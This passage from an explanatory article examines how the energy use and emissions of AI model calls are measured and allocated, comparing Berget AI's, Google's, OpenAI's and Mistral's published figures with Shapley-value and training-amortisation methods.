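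Berget AI converts energy into emissions by multiplying it by the PUE and by the regional grid's average carbon intensity over a year. It models the PUE from the local climate, at about 1.15 in the Nordic countries and up to 1.8 or more in hot places. The grid figure is location-based, so Berget AI uses 8 grams per kWh for Sweden, although it puts the fossil-free mix available under a power contract at about 2.5. The software raises the grid figure by 15% during the day and lowers it to 70% of the average at night. These fixed factors are meant to give a slightly high result over a full day, but they don't replace hourly data. On a grid with a lot of solar power, for example, midday can be cleaner than night.

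The last term is manufacturing, at about 1,000 kg of CO2 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server. Berget AI spreads this over five years and gives an uncertainty of 30% to 50%, because chip makers do not publish the data. Unlike standby energy, the manufacturing share of a call does not rise when the machine is less busy. As with the formula from Fernandez and colleagues, the manufacturing emissions for idle time are therefore not assigned to any call.

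After each month, Berget AI compares the sum of its estimates with the metered consumption, divides the monthly total among the calls and adjusts its assumptions. This check can catch a wrong total, but not an unfair division of a correct total between long and short calls, because the meter reading would be the same either way.

### The same call in Sweden, Ireland, Germany and Texas

Berget AI's regional comparison uses a typical call to Kimi K3, with 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens, which takes about 4 watt-hours. The company gives the totals and says that manufacturing accounts for 89% of the Swedish one. The split in the other rows can be calculated from that share because the hardware is the same everywhere.

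| | Grid average, g per kWh | Manufacturing, g | Electricity, g | Total, g per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Ireland | 224 | 0.34 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 337 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Texas | 333 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Germany and Texas have almost the same grid intensity, but the Texas call emits 0.7 grams more. The difference comes from cooling, which the method estimates from the climate rather than from any particular data centre. If the PUE for Texas is taken as 1.8, a call to a data centre there that cooled as efficiently as a Nordic one would emit about 2.2 grams, less than in Germany.

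The figures also changed on the day of release. The version Berget AI had sent to journalists under embargo gave 1.2 grams for Ireland, 2.1 for Germany and 3.9 for Texas. A review of the grid data then reduced the ratio between Texas and Sweden from 10 to 8.5. *De visar utsläppen för varje AI-fråga* (Kjellén, 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Impact Loop, still has the earlier numbers.

Manufacturing accounts for most of the Swedish figure, so the ratio depends heavily on how the method treats hardware. Berget AI counts the manufacturing emissions of refurbished equipment as zero, reasoning that they have already happened. By this method, a call on a refurbished server in Sweden would come to about 0.04 grams, and the figure for a new server in Texas would be more than 70 times as high. That reasoning is sound for deciding which existing machine to use, but in an attributional account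 it assigns all the manufacturing emissions to the first owner, however many years the second owner uses the server.

The use of an average grid figure matters at least as much. Berget AI notes that marginal figures may significantly change the result for Sweden, and in October it planned to add them to its calculator in November. Christian Landgren, the company's co-founder, told Kjellén that Sweden could export AI services instead of electricity. But if Swedish data centres use power that would otherwise be exported, power stations abroad have to replace it. At a hypothetical marginal intensity of 300 grams per kWh, the Swedish call would emit about 1.7 grams, more than the Irish call does at Ireland's grid average.

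The figure of 4 watt-hours is high. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for very large models in large-scale, optimised services. Kimi K3 is a big model and 5,000 tokens is a long input, which explains some of the gap. Another likely reason is that few calls share the machine. Spreading 1,000 kg over five years gives one accelerator about 6.3 milligrams of manufacturing emissions per second, so 0.34 grams corresponds to about 53 seconds of its time, or nearly seven seconds of sole use of a server with eight accelerators.

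### How ordinary software is metered, and who owns idle power

The problem of dividing a machine's electricity among its users predates language models. Many processors have an energy counter that records the total joules the chip has used. A measuring tool reads the counter before and after a program runs and takes the difference. According to its *Methodology*, the widely used open-source tool CodeCarbon then multiplies the energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity.

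If several programs ran during the measurement, the tool usually divides the energy among them in proportion to their processor time, which the operating system records for each program. Suppose the counter rises by 600 joules in ten seconds, while the programs together use 12 seconds of processor time across several cores. The tool assigns 150 joules to a program that used 3 of those 12 seconds.

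Now suppose the chip would have used 300 of the 600 joules with nothing running. Dividing by processor time also assigns our program a quarter of those 300 joules, although it did not cause them. In Google's data centres, about 60% of server energy depends on how many servers are switched on and 40% on the work they do, according to figures cited in *Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025).

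Idle power has no natural owner, because no single program causes it and all of them need the machine to be on. Landgren told Kjellén that dividing the emissions of idling servers was one of the judgement calls that made exact figures surprisingly hard to produce. Researchers and companies have settled on quite different rules:

- Google's method, as Han and colleagues summarise it, divides idle energy according to the capacity each customer has reserved and the rest according to processor use. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* adds that the reports it gives customers use machine-level data and hourly grid factors, and that no third party has verified them. (Google's own figure per prompt has a separate share for idle machines.)
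- *FaasMeter* (2024), an energy meter for small programs that a cloud provider starts on demand, divides idle power evenly among them.
- Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JouleShare*, subtract idle power and assign it to nobody, reasoning that it does not depend on which calls run.
- Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, count idle power while the machine is serving calls but not in the gaps between them.

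The last two papers appeared three months apart and share most of their authors. In the second, idle power made up 24% to 46% of the energy used while serving, so subtracting it can lower the figure for a call by almost half. Subtracting idle power is reasonable for comparing two calls on one machine, but a provider cannot do so if it wants the energy counted for its calls to add up to the total on its electricity bill.

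Han and colleagues argue for another rule, under which programs that run in the busiest hour carry more of the fixed burden, because a provider buys enough servers to meet demand in that hour. A backup job that runs at 3 a.m. on otherwise idle servers does not require the provider to buy more.

### Why a batch makes energy a joint cost

Calls in a batch share the energy for reading the model's parameters as well as idle power, because the accelerators read the parameters only once per pass. Using a small model on one Nvidia H100 accelerator, Luo and colleagues measured 2.66 joules for a pass that served one call and 9.15 joules for a pass that served 256, or an average of 0.036 joules per call. Each extra call added only about 0.025 joules, so assigning each of the 256 calls only the energy it added would account for 6.5 of the 9.15 joules. The calls use the remaining energy jointly, since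 the server uses it once per pass whichever calls are present.

In this example with invented numbers, a server uses 80 watt-hours per minute to stay on and read the parameters, regardless of how many calls it handles. A short call of 1,000 tokens adds 0.2 watt-hours, and a long call of 9,000 tokens, most of them input, adds 0.8 watt-hours. Every call lasts the full minute. In a quiet minute, the server handles two short and two long calls and uses 82 watt-hours. In a busy minute, it handles 20 of each and uses 100 watt-hours.

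| Rule | Quiet minute: short call, Wh | Quiet minute: long call, Wh | Busy minute: short call, Wh | Busy minute: long call, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20.5 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| By tokens | 4.1 | 36.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| By marginal cost | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The short call is assigned between 0.2 and 20.5 watt-hours, depending on the method. Equal shares and the token rule both account for all the electricity, and their figures fall by a factor of eight when the server is busy. The marginal figures stay the same when the server is busy, but they leave 80 watt-hours unassigned each minute.

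The marginal figure is the right one for someone deciding whether to send one more short call, since not sending it would save 0.2 watt-hours. It understates the energy added by a company about to send millions of calls a day. If the server is full at 40 calls, the next 40 need a second server and another 100 watt-hours, so sustained growth adds 2.5 watt-hours per call, the same as the average in a busy minute.

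### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint cost that reflects what each participant adds and still assigns the whole total. Participants are treated as joining one at a time, and each is charged the cost they add on arrival. Because that charge depends on the order of joining, each participant's share is the average of their charges over every possible order.

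Suppose Anna's call would take 9 watt-hours if the server handled it alone and Ben's would take 12, but together they take 15.

| Order of joining | Anna adds, Wh | Ben adds, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Anna first | 9 | 6 |
| Ben first | 3 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 9 |

Assigning Anna and Ben only their marginal energy use, meaning what each adds when the other is already there, would give Anna 3 watt-hours and Ben 6, with 6 left over. The Shapley value divides those 6 equally between them. In the busy server example, it gives each call its own energy plus an equal share of the 80 watt-hours. The short call gets 20.2 watt-hours in the quiet minute and 2.2 in the busy one, while the long call gets 20.8 and 2.8.

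For any number of calls, where E is the energy the server uses for a group of calls, the formula is:

share of a call = average over all orders of [E(earlier calls and this one) − E(earlier calls)]

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the total energy among calls that has all four of these properties: The shares add up to the total. Two calls that have the same effect on the total get the same share. A call that never adds energy gets a share of zero. If the analyst splits the total into parts, such as processor and memory, a call's shares of the parts add up to its share of the whole.

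The drawback is that the analyst must measure the energy of every possible group of calls, which means 255 runs for eight calls and over four billion for 32. *JouleShare* reports all 255 runs for each of 80 sets of eight calls, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Serving eight calls as one batch used 77% less energy than serving them one after another. Dividing the batch's energy among the calls in proportion to their tokens assigned roughly a quarter of it to the wrong calls, judged by the Shapley value. In the most extreme case, the token rule assigned 2,528 joules to a call with 8,254 input tokens, whose Shapley share was 975. The rule counted input and output tokens equally, although an input token takes less energy.

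Because providers usually charge more for output, Luo and colleagues counted each output token as five in their later tests. They also avoided the billions of runs. In models that use all their parameters for each token, the shared part of every pass uses a nearly constant amount of energy. Each call's Shapley value is therefore its own energy plus an equal part of the shared energy of every pass it takes part in. If Anna's answer ends after 100 passes and Ben's after 300, their calls split the shared energy of the first 100, and Ben's call is assigned all the shared energy of the other 200. On live servers, calls start and end at different times, so removing one also changes which of the others run together. The researchers correct for this by replaying the server's schedule on an ordinary processor.

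They checked this shortcut against more than half a million measured runs. Their error measure counts each misassigned joule twice, once for the call that gets too much energy and once for the call that gets too little, so half of it is the share of energy assigned to the wrong calls. For batches of 8 to 256 calls that start together, this share was at most about 2% with the shortcut and between 7% and 31% with the token rule. The token rule's error also varied with the type of work. In groups of eight calls with lengths taken from real services, it was about 9% for a coding service with long inputs and short outputs, and about 49% for a service that runs agents.

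Caching increased the token rule's error. When several calls begin with the same text, the server processes that text once, and the Shapley value splits the energy used equally among those calls. A token rule that counts cached input as newly processed misallocated well over half the energy of two groups of agent calls. Luo and colleagues also tested the rule used by Neuralwatt, an American provider that sets its prices by energy. Neuralwatt meters the server's energy and divides it among calls according to their share of the tokens in progress, which misallocated 10% to 18%.

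### What simpler rules get wrong in shared data centres

Han and colleagues applied the same test to ordinary cloud programs, where the fixed burden includes manufacturing the servers. They tested a simple rule of the kind providers use, which divides idle energy and manufacturing by reserved capacity over time, as SCI does for hardware, and the remaining energy by processor use. In 10,000 simulated schedules with changing demand, the fixed burdens this rule assigned differed from the Shapley value by about 80% on average. Assigning more of the burden to busy times, in proportion to demand, reduced the difference to 31%. Their own method, Fair-CO2, had an average difference of 19%. It treats periods of time, instead of individual programs, as the participants, which makes the calculation feasible for a large data centre.

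Interference between programs on the same machine caused a smaller error. Programs compete for memory and processor cores, and some slow others more than they are slowed themselves. A simulation of gravitational forces ran 87% longer beside a geometry program, which ran only 39% longer. A rule based on time then assigns a larger share to the program that was slowed more, even though its neighbour caused the delay. Across 10,000 simulated combinations, the simple rule was off by about 10% on average and 32% for the worst-affected program, while Fair-CO2 was off by about 2% and 5%.

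All these errors are measured against the Shapley value, which is a definition of fairness that a meter can't confirm. Under the Shapley value, a call's share depends on which other calls run beside it. When Luo and colleagues served the same 32 calls in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, the calls' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. *Cinergy deterministic power monitoring for carbon accounting* instead aims to always give the same power estimate for the same virtual machine usage. A programmer who wants to know whether a code change saved energy needs that consistency, but a provider dividing up last month's electricity doesn't.

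Berget AI's method gives relatively stable figures because it divides the hardware by the average number of users over the day. Two identical calls at the same hour get the same figure, even if one ran in a crowded batch and the other almost alone. Berget AI could calculate each call's actual share, because it runs the servers and can record which calls were in each pass.

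## Google's measurement of a median Gemini prompt

Google, like Berget AI, runs its own servers and can meter them. In August 2025 it published the most detailed energy figure that any large provider has released from its own fleet. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) found that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. All the authors worked at Google, and the data came from the company's internal monitoring.

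### What the 0.24 watt-hours include

Elsworth and colleagues drew the system boundary around equipment that Google controls and could make more efficient. They listed every model that serves the assistant, including supporting models for jobs such as classifying and routing prompts, and identified the machines assigned to each. They measured electricity at the machines' power supplies, so the readings cover the whole server and not only the chips. For each model, they added up at least a day of readings:

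- total energy = machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE
- overhead = machine power × time assigned to the model × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = idle power × idle time
- active energy = total − overhead − idle

Google split the active energy between the accelerators and the host (the processor and memory that run them) in proportion to the power each drew. It then divided each part by the number of prompts to get the figures for the whole fleet. The last column covers only the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

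| | Whole fleet, Wh | Share of total | Most efficient data centres, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 25% | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 8% | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

The paper also gives a lower figure of 0.10 watt-hours for the same service. To imitate a typical benchmark study, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active accelerators, and only in the most efficient data centres. Leaving out the other three components lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 watt-hours. Counting only those data centres lowers it further to 0.10, mainly because the machines there are busier.

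The idle component covers reserve machines and pauses between workloads. Google assigns this energy to the model and product the machines are reserved for, so a rarely used model has more idle energy per prompt. The idle component's 10% share is not comparable with the 24% to 46% that Luo and colleagues measured, because they counted a machine's baseline power while it was serving calls, which Google includes in the active energy.

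Google excluded users' devices and outside networks because it does not control them. It excluded traffic within the data centre because it estimated the energy to be negligible for text, and left training for later work. Excluding what a company does not control is a rule from company accounting, but a life-cycle assessment should exclude only what would not change its conclusions. Devices and networks caused 45% of the climate effect of Stable Diffusion, although sending a picture takes far more data than sending a few paragraphs.

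Google gave every prompt to a model an equal share of that model's energy, so it didn't need a rule for dividing a batch's energy among long and short calls. The paper therefore has no separate figures for long and short prompts.

### How Google built the median

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then added up the models' prompts in that order until they reached half of the day's total. The average for the model at that point, 0.24 watt-hours, is their figure for the "median prompt". It is not the median of individually measured prompts.

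Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 prompts. A small model answers 400 of them at 0.1 watt-hours each, a medium model answers 450 at 0.24, and a large reasoning model answers 150 at 4. When the prompts are ranked by energy use, the 500th is one the medium model answered, so the median is 0.24 watt-hours. The mean is 0.75, and the large model uses 80% of the energy. If the large model's answers became twice as long and took 8 watt-hours each, the mean would rise to 1.35 and the median would stay at 0.24.

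The median can also fall when total energy hardly changes. If the assistant sent 150 of the medium model's prompts to the small model instead, the median would drop 58% to 0.1 watt-hours, while the mean would fall 3%.

Long prompts raise the published figure if the median model answers them, because they raise that model's average energy per prompt. Long prompts answered by a more energy-intensive model affect the figure only because they count towards finding the median. Google uses the median because a small share of prompts, either very long or served by rarely used models, takes a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers vary a lot over time and would pull the mean away from a typical user's energy use.

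That is a good reason to use the median for a typical prompt, but a customer who wants a total needs the mean. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated the use of language models at Australian universities, with six kinds of request from general chat to deep problem solving. The 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for about 60% of the total. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts understated the total by a factor of about 3.4 for current use, and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. Part of the shortfall comes from the skewed distribution and part from the additional calls that agents and tools make after each prompt. They chose the mix of tasks for illustration, so the exact factors are uncertain, but any distribution with a long upper tail has a mean above its median.

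Google also hasn't published the number of tokens in the median prompt or its answer, so a programmer who sends 20,000 tokens of code can't scale the 0.24 watt-hour figure to that length.

### Emissions, hardware and water

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt emits 0.03 grams of CO2e. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams, based on Google's 2024 market-based average of 94 grams per kWh. The other 0.010 grams are scope 1 and scope 3 emissions associated with the accelerators, processors and memory, including emissions from manufacturing them. Google divides the manufacturing emissions by machine time, so a prompt's share is smaller when it occupies a machine for less time.

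Google's location-based average for the same year was 345 grams per kWh. With that factor, the electricity would account for 0.083 grams and the total would be about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure. The hardware's share would fall from about 30% to 11%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that buying certificates makes the per-prompt emissions figure look better without reducing the data centre's emissions, and calls the location-based factor the real one. Elsworth and colleagues had already defended market-based accounting on the grounds that it follows the GHG Protocol and credits a company for the carbon-free energy it buys. Both factors are ways of allocating emissions, so neither is the real one. However, the GHG Protocol requires most companies to report both figures, and Google gives only the market-based figure per prompt. The paper includes both factors, so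 readers can calculate the location-based figure themselves.

The published water use, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, is similarly incomplete because it covers only water that evaporates while cooling the data centre. In *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026), researchers object that the figure would be far higher if it included the water that power stations use. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor of 4.35 litres per kWh for the power stations that supply Microsoft's data centres. At that rate, generating the electricity for a median Gemini prompt would take about another millilitre, bringing the total to five times Google's figure.

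### A 33-fold fall in one year

Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy of the median prompt fell by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The changes they list include:

- models that use only part of their parameters for each token
- arithmetic with fewer digits
- a small draft model whose guesses the main model checks
- smaller models trained to imitate larger ones
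- moving models between machines as demand changes.

Emissions per prompt fell further, by a factor of 44, because Google's market-based emissions per kWh also fell, from 135 to 94 grams.

A 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is well above the 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request that Alex de Vries published in 2023, a figure researchers now usually cite as far too high for current systems.

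The fall in the median applies to the assistant as a whole, not to any one model. When Google moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model, the median drops, as it did in the example, even if no model has become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues do not say how much of the factor of 23 came from moving prompts this way. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* says the quality of the answers improved over the same period, but the unit of measurement is one prompt, whatever the quality of the answer.

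Google's total electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to company reports cited in Joshi's *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026). Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) puts the increase at 37%, after 27% the year before. Joshi thinks generative AI almost certainly caused the growth. The totals also include training, search, video and cloud customers, so they can't confirm or refute the per-prompt figure, and they can rise even if energy per prompt falls sharply.

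### Does the boundary explain why figures disagree?

Elsworth and colleagues attribute tenfold differences between published estimates for similar tasks to the lack of an agreed measurement boundary. Bahi (2026) provides a way to test this explanation with *TokWatt*, an open database of 134 published estimates, from 13 sources, of the energy AI uses to perform a task. For each estimate, Bahi recorded which of five components it included: accelerators, host, idle capacity, facility overhead, and manufacturing.

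The recorded estimates have different boundaries. Of the 132 with an energy value, 127 count the accelerators and 112 count the host. Only Google's fully counts idle capacity, and none includes manufacturing.

Bahi then converted the estimates to a common boundary of server plus facility overhead. He multiplied those that count only accelerators by 1.72, which is Google's total divided by its accelerator energy. He multiplied those that lack only the overhead by 1.13, a typical PUE, and left the rest alone. (The 1.72 is slightly too high for this purpose, because Google's total includes idle machines and the common boundary does not. Without them the factor would be about 1.57.)

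Bahi attributes the spread in published figures to differences in both the boundary and the task, but his results suggest that the boundary is a minor cause. After conversion, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of 100. Only 22 of the 132 estimates needed any conversion, and no correction was larger than 1.72.

Estimates for the same kind of service vary less. Five of the 33 are for the standard model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a generic large model in normal commercial use, and they range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours, a factor of 1.8. Adding two other commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, widens the range to a factor of 4.

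Matching boundaries also doesn't correct for how busy the machines are. Multiplying Google's narrow figure of 0.10 watt-hours by 1.72 gives 0.17, which matches the total for all components in the most efficient data centres. The average for the whole fleet is 0.24, which is 40% higher.

Benchmarks can differ far more. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo and colleagues compare measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, after adjusting them for numerical precision. One benchmark reports 1.01 watt-hours per query and another 0.04. Both count mainly the accelerators' energy, so differences in what they include can't explain the 25-fold gap. The first benchmark ran one query at a time, while the second ran many together, as commercial services do.

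### OpenAI's figure and two models of commercial services

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a parenthesis that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, what an oven uses in a little over one second. He gave no method or boundary, and did not explain whether "the average query" is a mean or a typical case, which models it covers, or whether it includes pictures and long reasoning. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a real number to compare with much higher estimates in the press, but pointed out how much information was missing.

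Jegham and colleagues estimated the energy use of 30 models from how quickly their public interfaces answered, as recorded by the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis. They assumed which servers each model ran on and multiplied the answer time by a share of the server's power. For the largest models, they assumed a server with eight accelerators and batches of eight calls. They estimated that GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, used 0.42 watt-hours for 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

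The estimate depends as much on batch size as on speed, and would halve if OpenAI ran batches of 16 at the same speed. The method can also rank services in the wrong order, because larger batches make each answer slower but less energy-intensive, and Jegham and colleagues would count the slower answer as using more energy. This may partly explain why they estimated 29 watt-hours for a long prompt to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own servers but 7 on Microsoft's. They checked their GPT-4o estimate against Altman's figure, but this is weak confirmation because Altman did not say what his figure included.

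Oviedo and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, avoided having to estimate batch size by using published throughput data for fully loaded servers. They divided a server's power by the number of tokens it generates per second, then multiplied the result by the length of the answer and the PUE. They repeated this for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE, using three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median answer had 300 tokens, and the median energy was 0.31 watt-hours.

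| | Wh | What the number is | Idle machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Metered average for the model that serves the median prompt | Included |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Median of simulated queries | Left out |
| Altman | 0.34 | "Average query", no method given | Not stated |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 | Mean for a call of fixed length | Left out |

The fifth of Bahi's production estimates, 0.30 watt-hours for ChatGPT, comes from the research group Epoch AI. The agreement among the five estimates makes it unlikely that an ordinary chat answer in 2025 used several watt-hours. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the exact value, because they are different kinds of average. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion of their simulated queries would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each. That total includes an extra 31% for idle capacity,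 uneven demand and networks. Without it, the mean is about 0.56 watt-hours, nearly twice the median from the same simulation.

### No provider figure for coding agents

The agreement also applies only to short answers. For reasoning or agent tasks with a median output of 5,000 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.9 watt-hours per query. Jegham and colleagues estimate 34 watt-hours for a long prompt to GPT-5 with high reasoning. Coding agents also process very long inputs. Oviedo and colleagues assumed 500 input tokens and warn that reading 100,000 would take substantially more energy, although caching reduces the increase. They also excluded the energy used to call tools and coordinate an agent's steps.

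According to Bahi's review, no large provider, including Google, had published measurements of the energy used for coding or other agent tasks by October 2026. Mukherjee was still discussing the 2025 Gemini figure in November 2026. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes Google as the most open provider about the energy used to run models. Amazon's cloud business launched a sustainability console in April 2026 that reports emissions by service and region but not per token, and Microsoft gives its customers no separate figure for AI. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no sustainability reports or detailed emissions data.

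Google could apply its existing method to a coding agent. It would divide the energy used by all the machines that serve the agent by the number of prompts people send, so the result would include every model call those prompts triggered. For the result to be useful to a programmer, Google would also have to report the length of the tasks and the mean as well as the median.

Outsiders have started to produce their own estimates. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) produced theirs, in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, because AI companies "offer little transparency". Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, from September 2026, covers both chats and coding-agent sessions. The group measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs, then matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. Its estimates include idle capacity and manufacturing, including construction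 of the data centre.

The dashboard's default settings assume a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams of CO2e per kWh. One kWh of server electricity then causes about 930 grams of emissions. With Google's market-based factor and its average PUE of 1.09, it causes about 100 grams.

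## Mistral's life-cycle assessment and the sharing-out of training

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle assessment that included training, which Google's paper a month later left out of its figure for a median Gemini prompt. The assessment, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), covers Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with support from ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

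### What the assessment counted

The study aimed to quantify the greenhouse-gas emissions, water consumption and resource depletion caused by developing and using the model. Mistral AI followed a method from the French standards body AFNOR and states that the study complies with ISO 14044 and the GHG Protocol's Product Standard. It published totals up to January 2025 and separate results for a 400-token answer, about a page of text, from its assistant Le Chat. *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, gives the shares of the main stages from the company's infographic.

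| | Greenhouse gases | Water | Minerals and metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to January 2025 | 20,400 t CO2e | 281,000 m³ | 660 kg antimony eq. |
| Share from training and running the model | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
| Share from making, transporting and scrapping servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| One 400-token answer | 1.14 g CO2e | 45 mL | 0.16 mg antimony eq. |

Network traffic caused less than 1% of the impact in each category, and other stages, such as building data centres, caused the rest. Servers accounted for only a ninth of the emissions but most of the resource depletion, so a study limited to carbon would have made the hardware look unimportant.

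Antimony equivalent is a measure of how much a product draws down scarce minerals and metals. Analysts give each material a factor that compares its scarcity with that of antimony, a metal-like element:

factor = (yearly extraction ÷ reserves²) ÷ (the same quantity for antimony)

A metal that miners extract at the same rate as antimony, but from reserves a tenth the size, has a factor of 100. The analyst multiplies the mass of each material by its factor and adds the results. Mistral AI gives gold a factor of 2.35, so the 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent for an answer correspond to about 0.07 milligrams of gold. The measure covers only scarcity, not the pollution that mines cause.

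The figures for an answer exclude users' devices but include a share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers. Mistral AI used the location-based method for electricity. Its figure of 1.14 grams per answer is 38 times Google's 0.03 grams for a median prompt, and about 13 times the 0.09 grams that Google's location-based factor would give. The remaining 13-fold gap could come from longer answers, less efficient servers, dirtier grids or a broader boundary.

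Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, because Mistral AI did not publish the energy used per answer. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) criticises this omission. Readers can't work out the energy from the emissions figure either, because emissions per kWh vary between grids. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used about 3 watt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, but more than 50 watt-hours on the French grid, which emits about 22 grams per kWh.

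The results are also hard to extend to newer models. Mistral AI found that impacts are roughly proportional to model size for the same number of tokens. According to *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, the company's current largest model has one trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them at a time. Scaling by total parameters would multiply the footprint of an answer by eight, whereas scaling by active parameters would cut it by 60%.

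### Does the total include the model's use?

Mistral AI presents the 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training Large 2, but in the same sentence describes them as the impact "after 18 months of usage". The DeepLearning.AI article attributes the whole amount to training, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributes it to training and 18 months of operation. Large 2 came out in July 2024, six months before the cut-off date, so the 18 months probably include its development.

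The infographic combines training and inference in one share, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Hugging Face, citing a paywalled article, reports that the company said training caused 95% of the model's life-cycle emissions. If that is correct and the total covers both training and use, answers account for about 1,000 tonnes, or some 900 million answers at 1.14 grams each. Dividing the training emissions among them would add about 22 grams to each answer, making its footprint 20 times the published figure.

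Those 900 million answers would account for 5% of the emissions, 14% of the water and 22% of the resource depletion. The split between training and inference therefore differs for each category.

Mistral AI proposes requiring developers to publish the total impact of training a model and the impact per answer, while keeping the ratio of inference to total life-cycle impact optional. Without that ratio or a count of answers, customers can't calculate how much of the training impact to assign to the answers they receive.

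### Dividing training by an unknown number of answers

Even Mistral AI could not have known in January 2025 how many answers Large 2 would eventually give. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, examine this problem. All of them work at Amazon, which sells computing for AI. Their starting point is a simple division:

training share per request = total training emissions ÷ all requests over the model's life

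The analyst first has to decide what counts as training. For BLOOM, an open language model, Bashir and colleagues give 24.7 tonnes of CO2e for the electricity the GPUs used for computing in the final run alone. Adding idle servers and shared infrastructure brings the figure to 39.3 tonnes, and adding hardware manufacturing brings it to 50.5. With experiments, failed runs and evaluation, the total is 123.8 tonnes, five times the first figure.

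The analyst also needs a unit to divide by, and Bashir and colleagues compare several:

- Requests are easy to count and forecast, but one request can take 6 to 25 times as much energy as another.
- Tokens follow the computing work more closely, and providers already count them for billing, but they fit poorly with images or sound and don't fully reflect the cost of reasoning.
- Seconds of accelerator time follow the work best, but customers can't see them and providers find them hard to forecast.
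- Revenue or business value would make a model's footprint depend on how profitably its owner sells it.

They recommend tokens for language models, with accelerator time as a second measure for comparing different kinds of model.

Finally, the analyst has to forecast how long the model will last and how many people will use it. Bashir and colleagues list commercial models that stayed in service for 13 to 25 months. The number of requests varies far more, and nobody can count them all for an open model that thousands of organisations run on their own machines.

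Bashir and colleagues conclude that per-request figures for the same training run can differ by an order of magnitude. The fivefold range in BLOOM's boundary and the twofold range in service life are enough to produce that difference. Bashir and colleagues also give a range of more than two orders of magnitude by multiplying in the factor of 6 to 25 between requests. The product is 60 to 250, so it does not always reach two orders. That last factor also changes only how the training is divided among requests, so the average per request stays the same.

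The following example uses invented numbers. Training a model emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2e, and the provider expects the model to serve 20 trillion tokens over 24 months. The table shows the training emissions assigned to 1,000 tokens under three rules.

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served so far, trillions | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Tokens served in that month, trillions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
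| Divided by tokens served to date | 5.0 g | 1.7 g | 0.83 g |
| Divided by expected lifetime tokens | 0.50 g | 0.50 g | 0.50 g |
| Equal monthly charge over a 24-month life | 0.83 g | 0.52 g | 0.42 g |

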